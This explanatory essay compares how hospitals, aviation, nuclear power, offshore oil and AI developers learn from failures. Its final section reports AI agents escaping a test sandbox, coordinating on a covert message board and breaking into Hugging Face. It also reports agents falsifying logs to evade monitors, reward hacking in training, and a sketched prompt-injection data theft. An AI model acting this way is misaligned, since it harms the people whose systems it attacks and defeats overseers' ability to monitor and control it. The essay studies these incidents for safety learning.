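Deaths caused by anaesthesia are so rare that the trial can't rule out that oximeters save some lives. If one patient in 50,000 dies from an undetected lack of oxygen, a trial of 20,000 patients would include no such death about two times in three, even if nobody used an oximeter. The mechanism is convincing enough that few anaesthetists would now work without one. But this evidence doesn't show how much of the fall in deaths is due to monitoring, or to either strategy.

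### Safety cases on the ward

A small number of National Health Service hospitals have tried a more formal kind of foresight. In the Safer Clinical Systems programme, the Health Foundation, a British charity, helped teams at these hospitals use methods from hazardous industries. Each team chose a process, such as prescribing or handing patients over, and described how it worked in practice. It then listed the hazards, introduced controls and wrote a safety case.

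The teams found serious hazards, many of which staff already knew about. But as with root cause analysis, the people who understood a hazard often lacked the authority to remove it and could more easily change a form or a procedure.

A written safety case might still help by drawing the hazard to the attention of managers who do have that authority. It also creates an awkward choice for them, because doing nothing is hard to defend later if a document has honestly described the danger. The programme can't show whether patients came to less harm, because it had only a few teams, working on different processes, and no comparison wards.

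### Matching the strategy to the work

The mixed results may partly reflect differences between kinds of care. Vincent and Amalberti (2016) argue in *Safer Healthcare* that hospitals contain several kinds of work, each needing its own approach to safety, and they distinguish three approaches.

| Approach | Where it fits in a hospital | What keeps patients safe | How people learn |
|---|---|---|---|
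| **Ultra-safe** | Radiotherapy, blood transfusion, pharmacy | Standard procedures, automation and outside supervision | Analysts find the causes of accidents and remove them |
| **High reliability** | Much ward care, planned surgery | A prepared team that spots trouble and adapts together | The team studies failures to handle similar situations better |
| **Ultra-adaptive** | Trauma, highly innovative treatment | Expert judgement and a small core of firm rules | People work alongside experts and learn their own limits |

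Error elimination fits the ultra-safe setting best. In radiotherapy, staff can repeat nearly the same steps for every patient, so a cause of error they remove is likely to stay removed. An emergency team may never see the same combination of injuries, staff shortages and delays again. The visible limits that Flach emphasizes are more useful there, because they help people in situations that no procedure covers.

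The vincristine minibag fits this pattern because it moves the critical step from the bedside to the pharmacy, where staff can prepare every dose the same way.

The same team may also need different approaches on different days. An emergency surgery team can follow its usual routines on a Tuesday morning, when it has senior staff and a working laboratory, but on a Sunday night it may have neither and has to improvise. Many hospitals use the same surgeons for planned and emergency operations on the same day, so emergencies keep disrupting the routine. Vincent and Amalberti recommend separate teams, which can reduce the need to improvise.

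But the safest approach often depends on refusing risk. European airlines grounded their planes in 2010 because of ash from an Icelandic volcano. An emergency department can't turn patients away until conditions improve, and many patients would be worse off if surgeons declined every dangerous operation. Even when a unit gets excellent results by doing only one operation, such as hernia repair, part of the reason may be that it chooses healthier patients.

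Vincent and Amalberti suggest that an organisation can become about ten times safer without changing its approach, but that larger gains require more stable conditions and usually outside pressure. Their evidence for the factor of ten is weak. They note that fatal accident rates in deep-sea fishing vary by a factor of 4 among French ship owners and 9 worldwide, and that airline accident rates in Africa were about 12 times those in Western countries. These figures compare operators with different equipment, weather and money, so they don't show that an operator with a high accident rate could reach the lowest through a safety programme.

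Fishing skippers, like Rasmussen's drivers with anti-lock brakes, might offset added safety by taking more risks. Skippers told researchers they wanted a better anti-collision system for high seas and poor visibility, partly because it would let them move more freely while trawling.

The argument for matching strategies to settings is sensible, but Vincent and Amalberti acknowledge that it still needs testing in practice. Researchers could check its prediction that removing the causes of past incidents should reduce harm more in a transfusion service than in an emergency department.

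### What a direct comparison would need

None of the studies described above compares how error elimination and safety management affect patient harm. Haynes and Pronovost tested particular measures, the national counts reflect the combined effect of everything hospitals did, and anaesthetists used both strategies together.

A fair trial would randomly assign hospitals to base their safety changes on either their own past incidents or an analysis of what could go wrong. Both groups would need the same staff time and budget for changes. Otherwise, one group might do better only because it had more money to buy better equipment. Researchers could also give half the hospitals in each group an engineer and the authority to redesign equipment, to help test whether the source of the evidence matters more than the strength of the remedy.

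Researchers would have to count harm from patients' records, not incident reports, as in a trial of Safety-II. ADvancing States' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* describes an inspector general's report that found hospitals had missed half of the harm events outside reviewers identified. Trained reviewers would read random samples of records without knowing which group a hospital was in.

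In Massachusetts, a preventable adverse event occurred in 6.8% of admissions. If one strategy reduced this to about 5.4% and the other had no effect, researchers would need to review about 4,900 records in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Serious preventable events occurred in 1% of admissions, and detecting a fall of one-fifth would take about 35,000 records in each group. Both numbers could easily triple, because patients in the same hospital share staff and equipment and their records are therefore not fully independent.

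A trial of that size is feasible for common harms such as drug reactions, falls and infections, particularly if a health system already reviews records every year. It would not show whether remedies prevent very rare accidents. Bates and colleagues found only one preventable death in 2,809 admissions. For accidents as rare as a spinal injection of vincristine, hospitals will have to keep judging a remedy mainly by how it works and how difficult it makes it to commit the mistake.

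## What do aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil show?

An accident in aviation, nuclear power or offshore oil can kill hundreds of people, but years may pass before there is another to study. These industries have long investigated failures and tried to predict them, so they are a good place to look for evidence of which strategy works.

### How much safer is flying?

Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* describes a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT, who compared passenger deaths on scheduled flights worldwide with the number of passenger boardings. MIT News reports their rates for 1978 to 2007, and another MIT News item gives the rate for the decade before.

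| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| **1968–1977** | 1 in 350,000 |
| **1978–1987** | 1 in 750,000 |
| **1988–1997** | 1 in 1.3 million |
| **1998–2007** | 1 in 2.7 million |
| **2008–2017** | 1 in 7.9 million |
| **2018–2022** | 1 in 13.7 million |

Airline passengers' risk of death has halved about every nine years, but the latest rates depend heavily on single crashes. A study reported by MIT News puts the risk in the two safest groups of countries at about 1 in 80 million for 2018–2022. One crash in China caused 123 of the 153 passenger deaths in those groups. Without it, the risk would have been about 1 in 400 million.

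More recent years look less impressive, and the death rate per boarding in 2025 was probably no better than the 2018–2022 average. An Air India crash at Ahmedabad and a collision over Washington killed about 290 airline passengers that year. With roughly 5 billion boardings worldwide, these two accidents alone come to about one death per 17 million boardings.

Over these decades, jet engines became more reliable, pilots began training in simulators, and forecasts and navigation improved. Nobody can neatly divide the gain in safety between Flach's two strategies, partly because many remedies belong to both. For instance, ground proximity warnings were developed after a long series of crashes in which pilots flew working aircraft into hillsides, and they alert pilots to a limit while there is still time to climb.

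### How the work is divided

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's pilots.

The accident led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, to require ground proximity warnings on airliners. It also led the FAA to set up a confidential reporting system with NASA in 1976. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which removes the names, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone.

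American aviation now has several sources of lessons. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates accidents in depth and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. Confidential reports cover events that ended harmlessly, but only if somebody noticed them and chose to report them. Airlines also collect data from ordinary flights, which can show, for example, that crews often approach a certain runway too fast, but not why. The ASIAS programme pools much of this material, and grew from 42 participating organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

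In *The gift of failure*, Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) describe aviation as expert at spreading lessons from accidents and near misses throughout the industry. They also want organisations to combine models that anticipate risk with feedback from events.

### An 83% fall, and who counted it

The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which government and industry formed in the late 1990s, set out to cut the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% in ten years. Its experts sorted past accidents by type and listed possible remedies. They scored each remedy on how likely it would have been to prevent the accident if it had worked perfectly, how confident they were that it would work, and how much the problem would still matter on future flights. After considering cost and difficulty, the team chose a package that included better terrain warnings and standard procedures for landing approaches.

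This was error elimination on a national scale, by people who had many accidents to compare and could change cockpits and rules.

The FAA, a member of the team, reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It gives the team part of the credit, along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so the 83% doesn't measure the team's effect alone.

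If American risk had only halved over the decade, as the world's roughly did, it would have fallen from 100 to 50 instead of 17, so the extra improvement removed about two-thirds of the risk that would have remained. Even this may overstate the team's effect. Its original target used 1994–1996 as the baseline, and in 1996 alone the ValuJet and TWA 800 disasters killed 340 people, so some improvement was likely anyway. The team's estimates for individual remedies have a different weakness, which is that they came from experts who already knew how each accident had unfolded.

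By the end of that decade, few recent American accidents were left to rank, so the team turned to forecasting. It used ASIAS to look for patterns in ordinary flights that might lead to the next crash, and aimed to halve the remaining risk by 2025. No accident on an American airline killed more than one passenger from February 2009 until January 2025, when the collision over Washington killed 60.

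### Do airlines learn from near misses?

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) asked whether airlines can keep getting safer once they have few accidents to learn from. They used data on 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to The Enterprise's *BYU study*. Airlines became safer after their own and other airlines' accidents, but learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious.

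According to Newswise, for example, airlines took notice of fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused crashes before. They paid little attention to aircraft that rolled along the runway when they should have been standing still, because no accident had yet started that way. If this account is right, airlines use near misses mainly to relearn the lessons of old accidents.

Some of this neglect may be sensible, since a kind of event that has never led to a crash may be less dangerous, and an airline can't investigate everything. Madsen also co-wrote the study of rocket launches whose method can show learning where there is none, and a similar flaw could exaggerate how much airlines learn from accidents. Such a flaw would less easily explain why two kinds of near miss had different effects.

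Regulators have tried to make airlines look ahead by requiring formal safety management systems, in which a company must search for hazards, control them and check that the controls work. The evidence that these systems prevent accidents is limited. Lynda Robson and colleagues (2007) reviewed studies of workplace safety systems, both voluntary and compulsory, and found too little good evidence to recommend for or against them. In a 2012 review for Australia's transport accident investigators, Matthew Thomas found few good studies from transport and no agreement on which parts of a system matter most.

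American airlines had to have safety management systems by 2018, when they already had almost no fatal accidents. We could therefore learn very little about the systems' effect by comparing accident rates before and after the rule.

### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an airliner from Kansas was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when an Army helicopter on a training flight hit it over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the collision the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001.

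The airliner was approaching Runway 33 from across the river. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum height of 200 feet. A controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner, and they said twice that they could see it and would keep clear. They may have been looking at another plane, since five were approaching from the south in the dark. The helicopter was also above the route's height limit, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

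The NTSB calculated that even a helicopter flying correctly, at 200 feet over the east bank, would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach, and that the gap would be smaller if the helicopter strayed towards the middle of the river. The chart and the angle of the approach were enough to work this out without an accident or a near miss.

There was also a great deal of data.

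| Source | What it contained | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilots' confidential reports, 2020–2024** | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport | Airlines and ASIAS |
| **Radar data, October 2021–December 2024** | 15,214 events in which a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, of which 85 were within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | FAA and ASIAS |
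| **Radar tracks of helicopters on Routes 1 and 4, 2018–2025** | 348 encounters with airplanes within 500 feet | FAA |
| **Collision-avoidance alerts on airliners, 2020–2025** | 13.9 per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| **Army near-miss reports, 2019–2025** | None near the airport | Army |

An analyst in 2024 would have had to know how these numbers compared with those at other airports to recognize the warning that looks obvious now. That comparison was hard to make because the FAA had no standard definition of "too close". Pilots near the airport often kept clear of each other by eye, which the rules allowed, and the radar counts don't separate those encounters from the rest.

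The only measure that allowed a comparison with other airports was the rate of collision-avoidance alerts, and it was reassuring, ranking the airport 114th of 257. But the system on an airliner stops issuing instructions to climb or descend when the aircraft is below 900 feet, so the measure missed conflicts close to the runway, where the danger was greatest.

The airport's own controllers gave warnings years before the accident, so hindsight bias can't account for them. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to Runway 33. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB found no written record of the request or of a reply.

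Later, the group asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the collision happened. The FAA's chart office refused because it used "hotspot" only for places on the ground.

The FAA's own checks failed too. Its rules required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but it could not produce a record of any review for Washington. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports that a computer system flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 for FAA staff to examine. The staff classed none as a near midair collision. They mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, not how likely a collision had been.

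Other people could not act because they didn't know about the problem. Helicopter crews often didn't know that they had set off an alarm in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety, so it did not know how often they flew too high. In the 13 months up to the accident, 49% of helicopter flights on that part of Route 4 exceeded the height limit at least once. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, adds that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

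The tower's controllers had meanwhile got used to handling more traffic than was comfortable, which they called "making it work". That fits Rasmussen's idea of drift. In 2023, the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they had one controller handle both helicopters and airplanes. On the night of the accident, one controller was handling both, with up to 12 aircraft on his frequency, although enough staff were present to split the work.

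A conflict alarm sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before the collision. Controllers heard such alarms often, and Homendy cites research that classed 81 to 87% of them as a nuisance. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, and they again said yes. The alarm made the limit visible, but it came late and looked the same as many nuisance alarms.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* gives the probable cause as the placement of helicopter Route 4 near a runway approach, the FAA's failure to review the route and act on recommendations, and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The FAA removed the dangerous section from its charts 44 days after the accident, about 12 years after controllers first asked it to.

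The case is awkward for both of Flach's camps. The controllers practised foresight well, using a near miss and radar data to identify the spot, but they had no power to move the route. The helicopter chart was itself a product of error elimination. The FAA published it in 1986 on the NTSB's advice, after a Boeing 727 had to abandon its take-off to avoid a helicopter about to cross its path.

A fair test of foresight would also count the warnings that were not followed by an accident. Controllers elsewhere may have asked the FAA to change dozens of routes where no collision has happened. But a gap of 75 feet was a good reason to act without waiting for statistics.

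### Meltdowns, predicted and observed

Nuclear engineers had to predict accidents from the start, because they could not wait to learn from a series of meltdowns. The Reactor Safety Study (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT (not the Rasmussen of Flach's commentary) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was the first large attempt to calculate the risk with fault trees and event trees. It analyzed two American reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation.

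On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested the valve had closed, but cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Another instrument made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

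The study had predicted part of this. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the study found that small leaks, stuck valves and human mistakes added more to the risk. The presidential commission on the accident pointed out that, by the study's figures, a small leak should have been expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years American plants had already run.

The study did not account for operators deliberately turning down a working safety system. Its analysts mostly considered people who failed to do something, such as open a valve, rather than people who did the wrong thing because their instruments had misled them. Leveson later designed STPA to find this kind of hazard.

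Hindsight could have helped here. In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the problem after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and the core was unharmed. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that other operators might make the same mistake, but the company had not sent its customers new instructions by the time of the accident.

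Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five cores have melted in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. How far off the prediction was depends on whether one counts accidents or melted cores.

| What to count | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cores worldwide** | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |
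| **Accidents worldwide** | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| **Accidents in the United States** | About 0.25 | 1 | 22% |

The first row exaggerates the failure, because the calculation treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as independent when one tsunami caused them all. The last row is closest to what the study was meant to predict, since Chernobyl had a very different design. But counting partial melting in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would make the prediction look worse.

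The estimate was therefore probably too optimistic for the world's reactors, but the American record can't refute it. Reviewers for the NRC had reached a more useful verdict in 1978, before the accident: the method was sound, but the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

### Scoring how close it came

In 1979 the NRC began a programme that combines the two strategies. Its analysts enter a real incident into a model of the plant and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. They call incidents above a certain probability accident sequence precursors.

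Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power, and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The other works, and no accident follows. The analyst asks how likely it was that the second generator would also have failed (1 in 50) and that the staff would then have been too slow to restore power (1 in 20). Multiplying these probabilities gives a score of 1 in 1,000, the level at which the NRC calls a precursor significant.

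The method helps counter outcome bias, because a harmless ending doesn't lower an incident's score. It also gives investigators a basis for choosing between incidents. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. Nobody had been hurt and no pipe had burst, but the NRC later put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which made the incident one of the most serious American precursors since Three Mile Island.

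A precursor score depends on the analysts' model of the plant. If they don't know that two generators share a fuel tank, they will treat their failures as independent and score the incident too low. The programme's first report, which covered 1969 to 1979, seems to have overestimated the risk. By adding up precursor scores, it estimated that American plants would suffer severe core damage roughly two to five times per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the about 4,500 reactor-years since then would have produced between 9 and 23 such accidents, but there have been none. Plants became safer after Three Mile Island, but the estimate, which the nuclear industry disputed at the time, was probably also too high.

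The FAA's computer system did something similar when it ranked encounters around Washington by how close the aircraft were and how fast they were converging. But the two agencies followed up differently. NRC analysts work out how near a plant came to an accident even if everyone followed the rules.

### After Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British sector of the North Sea. Maintenance workers had taken a safety valve off a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. The fire spread to large gas pipelines from neighbouring platforms, and 167 people died.

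The company, Occidental, had received both kinds of warning. In 1987 a worker died on the platform in an accident that exposed weaknesses in work permits and shift handovers. The same weaknesses later let the night shift start the pump. A consultant's report had also warned that a fire fed by a large supply of gas could destroy the structure within minutes.

Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. It moved responsibility for safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Operators had to submit a safety case for every installation and show that people could shelter from a fire long enough to escape. They also fitted valves that cut off the gas in seabed pipelines.

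No British platform has had a comparable disaster in the 38 years since, but this is weaker evidence that the new regime is safer than it sounds. If the old regime had continued to produce one such disaster every 20 years on average, roughly the rate between the start of British offshore production and 1988, the chance of having none in 38 years would be about 15%.

Gas and oil leaks are a better measure because there are many of them. The more serious leaks roughly halved between 1999–2000 and the middle of the 2000s. But safety cases had been compulsory since the early 1990s, and the fall coincided with a separate campaign by the regulator against leaks. In 2009–2010 the number rose from 61 to 85 in one year under the same regime. The figures also need adjusting for the platforms' age and how much oil and gas they handled.

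Two accidents in other countries can't settle whether safety cases work. The United States did not require them offshore, and in April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. But Australia had adopted safety cases, and in 2009 its Montara well blew out and leaked oil for more than ten weeks. Defenders of safety cases can argue that Montara doesn't count against them, because nobody died and separate rules governed the well itself.

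Companies matter as well as regimes. Denyer and Pilbeam, in *Learning from failures in complex systems*, describe three disasters at BP operations: an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, an oil spill from corroded pipelines in Alaska in 2006, and Deepwater Horizon. Investigators commented extensively on the first two, but similar problems with oversight and maintenance or procedures recurred. Denyer and Pilbeam also cite an analysis of public inquiries in which over 80% of the recommendations called for changes to organisation, management or procedures, which are harder to make than changes to equipment, such as installing a valve.

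The strongest argument for the British reforms comes from how the remedies work. A valve on the seabed can cut off gas of the kind that kept Piper Alpha burning, whether or not anyone has written a good safety case. The evidence that safety cases themselves reduced harm is much weaker.

### What a clean record proves

The 3/*n* rule, which limited what the Nimrod's 30 years without a fatal fire could show, applies to all these cases. If each trial has a small probability *p* of an accident, the chance of no accident in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without an accident, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

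ASIAS analysts counted 944,179 commercial flights in and out of the Washington airport between October 2021 and December 2024. None of them collided with a helicopter. The upper bound is

3 ÷ 944,179 ≈ 1 in 315,000 flights.

The airport handled about 290,000 of these flights a year, so an analyst could not have ruled out a true rate of nearly one collision a year from those 39 months alone. To show from its record alone that the rate was below 1 in 10 million flights, the airport would have needed 30 million flights, or about a century of traffic, without a collision.

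The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same for every flight. Over a century, the aircraft, the routes and the traffic would all change, so the early flights would be weak evidence of the risk on later ones.

Comparing two strategies takes even longer. Suppose regulators divided an industry at random into two equal halves, and one strategy had half the accident rate of the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would have to wait for about 46 accidents in one half and 23 in the other. If the world's 440 or so power reactors took part, and the worse half had meltdowns at the rate seen so far, the trial would last about 1,400 years.

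Regulators can learn sooner whether safety is improving by counting events that are more common than accidents. American reactors have had one meltdown but hundreds of precursors, so the NRC can tell within a few years whether serious precursors are becoming rarer. But the count has to capture the hazard in question, and the collision-avoidance alerts at Washington could not do that below 900 feet.

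## What can be learned from an AI system's failures?

Investigators of an AI failure can sometimes come close to rerunning it with one condition changed, by giving the same model the same task a hundred times. After the collision over Washington, nobody could fly the two aircraft again with the helicopter route moved to see whether they would have missed each other. AI investigators may also have a written record of nearly every step the model took. Most publicly reported AI failures come with neither repeated trials nor a record of the model's steps.

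### Databases built on news reports

The founders of the AI Incident Database modelled it on aviation's accident databases. But no agency investigates most AI failures, so the database relies mainly on news stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines the 962 incidents it held in March 2025, which were described in 4,743 reports. The incidents range from Tesla crashes and deepfake scams to a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. Only 48 had a formal public response, such as an explanation from the developer.

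A reporter can establish what the chatbot told people, but rarely why. Richards and colleagues accept the common criticism that news stories contain too little technical detail to help other developers avoid the same mistake. They mention one exception, a study by Carl Macrae that found 24 sources of risk behind the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Macrae had more information because transport investigators had published their findings. The number of entries also doesn't measure risk, because it depends on what journalists cover and nobody knows how often people used the same systems without trouble.

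*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three kinds of causes behind an AI agent's failures and the information an investigator needs to identify them. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent, such as a missing filter for hidden instructions. *Contextual factors* come from the agent's surroundings, in this case the malicious page. *Cognitive errors* are faults in how the agent handled information, such as treating a stranger's text as its user's wishes. To test these explanations, the investigator needs a log of the agent's actions, documents about the system, access to the system, and details of its tools. Companies consider much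 of this information sensitive, so public databases usually lack it.

Even a company with full access to its AI system may be unable to trace a failure to one cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The company suspected that several training changes had combined to cause this, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes more basic gaps. Regulators and databases disagree about whether an event that could have done harm but didn't is an incident, and they have no agreed way to count a failure that recurs in many copies of one model. AI also has no widely used system for recording near misses, which aviation has had since 1976. Automatic monitoring doesn't fill this gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors,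 reported 38.3% of incidents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents escaped the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

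*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

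OpenAI describes several earlier warnings in a technical report published the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes them as signs the company missed or failed to act on.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| **About 26 May** | Agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to do both |
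| **27 June** | An alarm led responders to a test whose agents were using a shared server as a message board | Staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| **5 July** | The server had failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and closed the known routes |
| **7 July** | OpenAI considered the problem dealt with and restarted the tests | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July |
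| **19 July** | An alarm showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in the next day |

Hindsight makes such a list look worse than it did at the time, because the list leaves out the alarms that led to nothing. But the responders on 27 June had already found the message board. They misjudged how much it mattered, and Fischhoff's students changed this kind of judgement once they knew an outcome. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance.

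The repairs of 5 and 6 July were a simple form of error elimination. OpenAI removed a shared password, blocked the paths that agents had exploited and wiped the old messages. But agents still had a shared server to write to, and many still had tasks they could not solve. During the weeks when an earlier board existed, OpenAI had also trained the agents that later set up a new one, and wiping the messages did not remove what the model had learned in training. Jens Rasmussen would have expected the problem to return, since he thought that if someone removes the "root cause" of an accident, the accident will probably happen later through another cause.

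### Evidence and causes

Wijk and colleagues had more evidence than most accident investigators ever see. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and nearly all the messages on the main board. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received almost all the transcripts of agents that had used the board, and substantially revised their account. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators did not study those that never found the board. Like Way and colleagues with their tapes of injured patients, they could not see how the uneventful cases differed.

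Three people with six days on OpenAI's premises could not read all this, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They also could not rule out that it had deceived them.

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The association is strong, but a hard task also keeps an agent working longer, which gives it more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets used the board more often.

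According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. That would be at least 269 tasks. If both figures are right, models must have produced correct answers to at least 71 of these tasks in some other way. This could easily have happened, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer.

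OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for a successful result and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to it. One agent that had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. During one of the research model's training runs, agents probed their surroundings in unauthorised ways more and more often. This plausibly explains the habit, but the outside review did not cover training.

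The explanation of the agents' motive changed as more evidence came in. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report still says they wanted to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would mark them, because they wrongly believed there was a checker that would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would probably not have prevented the attack.

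The two reports also seem to disagree about the logs. OpenAI says it observed no case in which the agents' attempts to falsify their actions changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had made a command or its result look like something else. These were small tests and easy to spot, and the two reports may be describing different logs. But investigators may not be able to trust an agent's logs as they would a flight recorder, which a pilot can't rewrite.

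### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI switched off ExploitGym, locked away the research model and removed the shared server from its research environment. It now requires agents doing risky work to run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls. These are strong actions on the scale hospitals use for root cause analysis, because they don't depend on anyone's vigilance. The new layers also resemble safety management, since OpenAI designed them assuming that agents will sometimes break through one.

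OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. On 27 June the staff on call let the test continue, but staff are now expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. The monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by about 20%, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

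OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI can check this by running the monitor on the old logs, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion that he would have noticed. But the company extended the monitor when it already knew what to look for. The result would be more convincing if OpenAI also reported the monitor's false-alarm rate, given how many nuisance alarms the Washington controllers had grown used to.

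One obvious gap in the plan is that its list of changes includes no general check for impossible tasks in other tests, even though OpenAI names such tasks as part of the cause.

### Another failure in September

On 20 September 2026, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how it had set up some services. Some of these weaknesses let the agents reach the internet. OpenAI repaired them and resumed training on 1 October.

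Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that one of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

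The September failure could just mean that the repairs were incomplete. In August, OpenAI had said that its new network restrictions were not yet complete, and a configuration error is a gap in that kind of control. But the failure could also show a limit of removing causes. If a research environment has hundreds of possible exits and its software changes every week, closing the exits that agents have already used may hardly reduce the chance that they find another.

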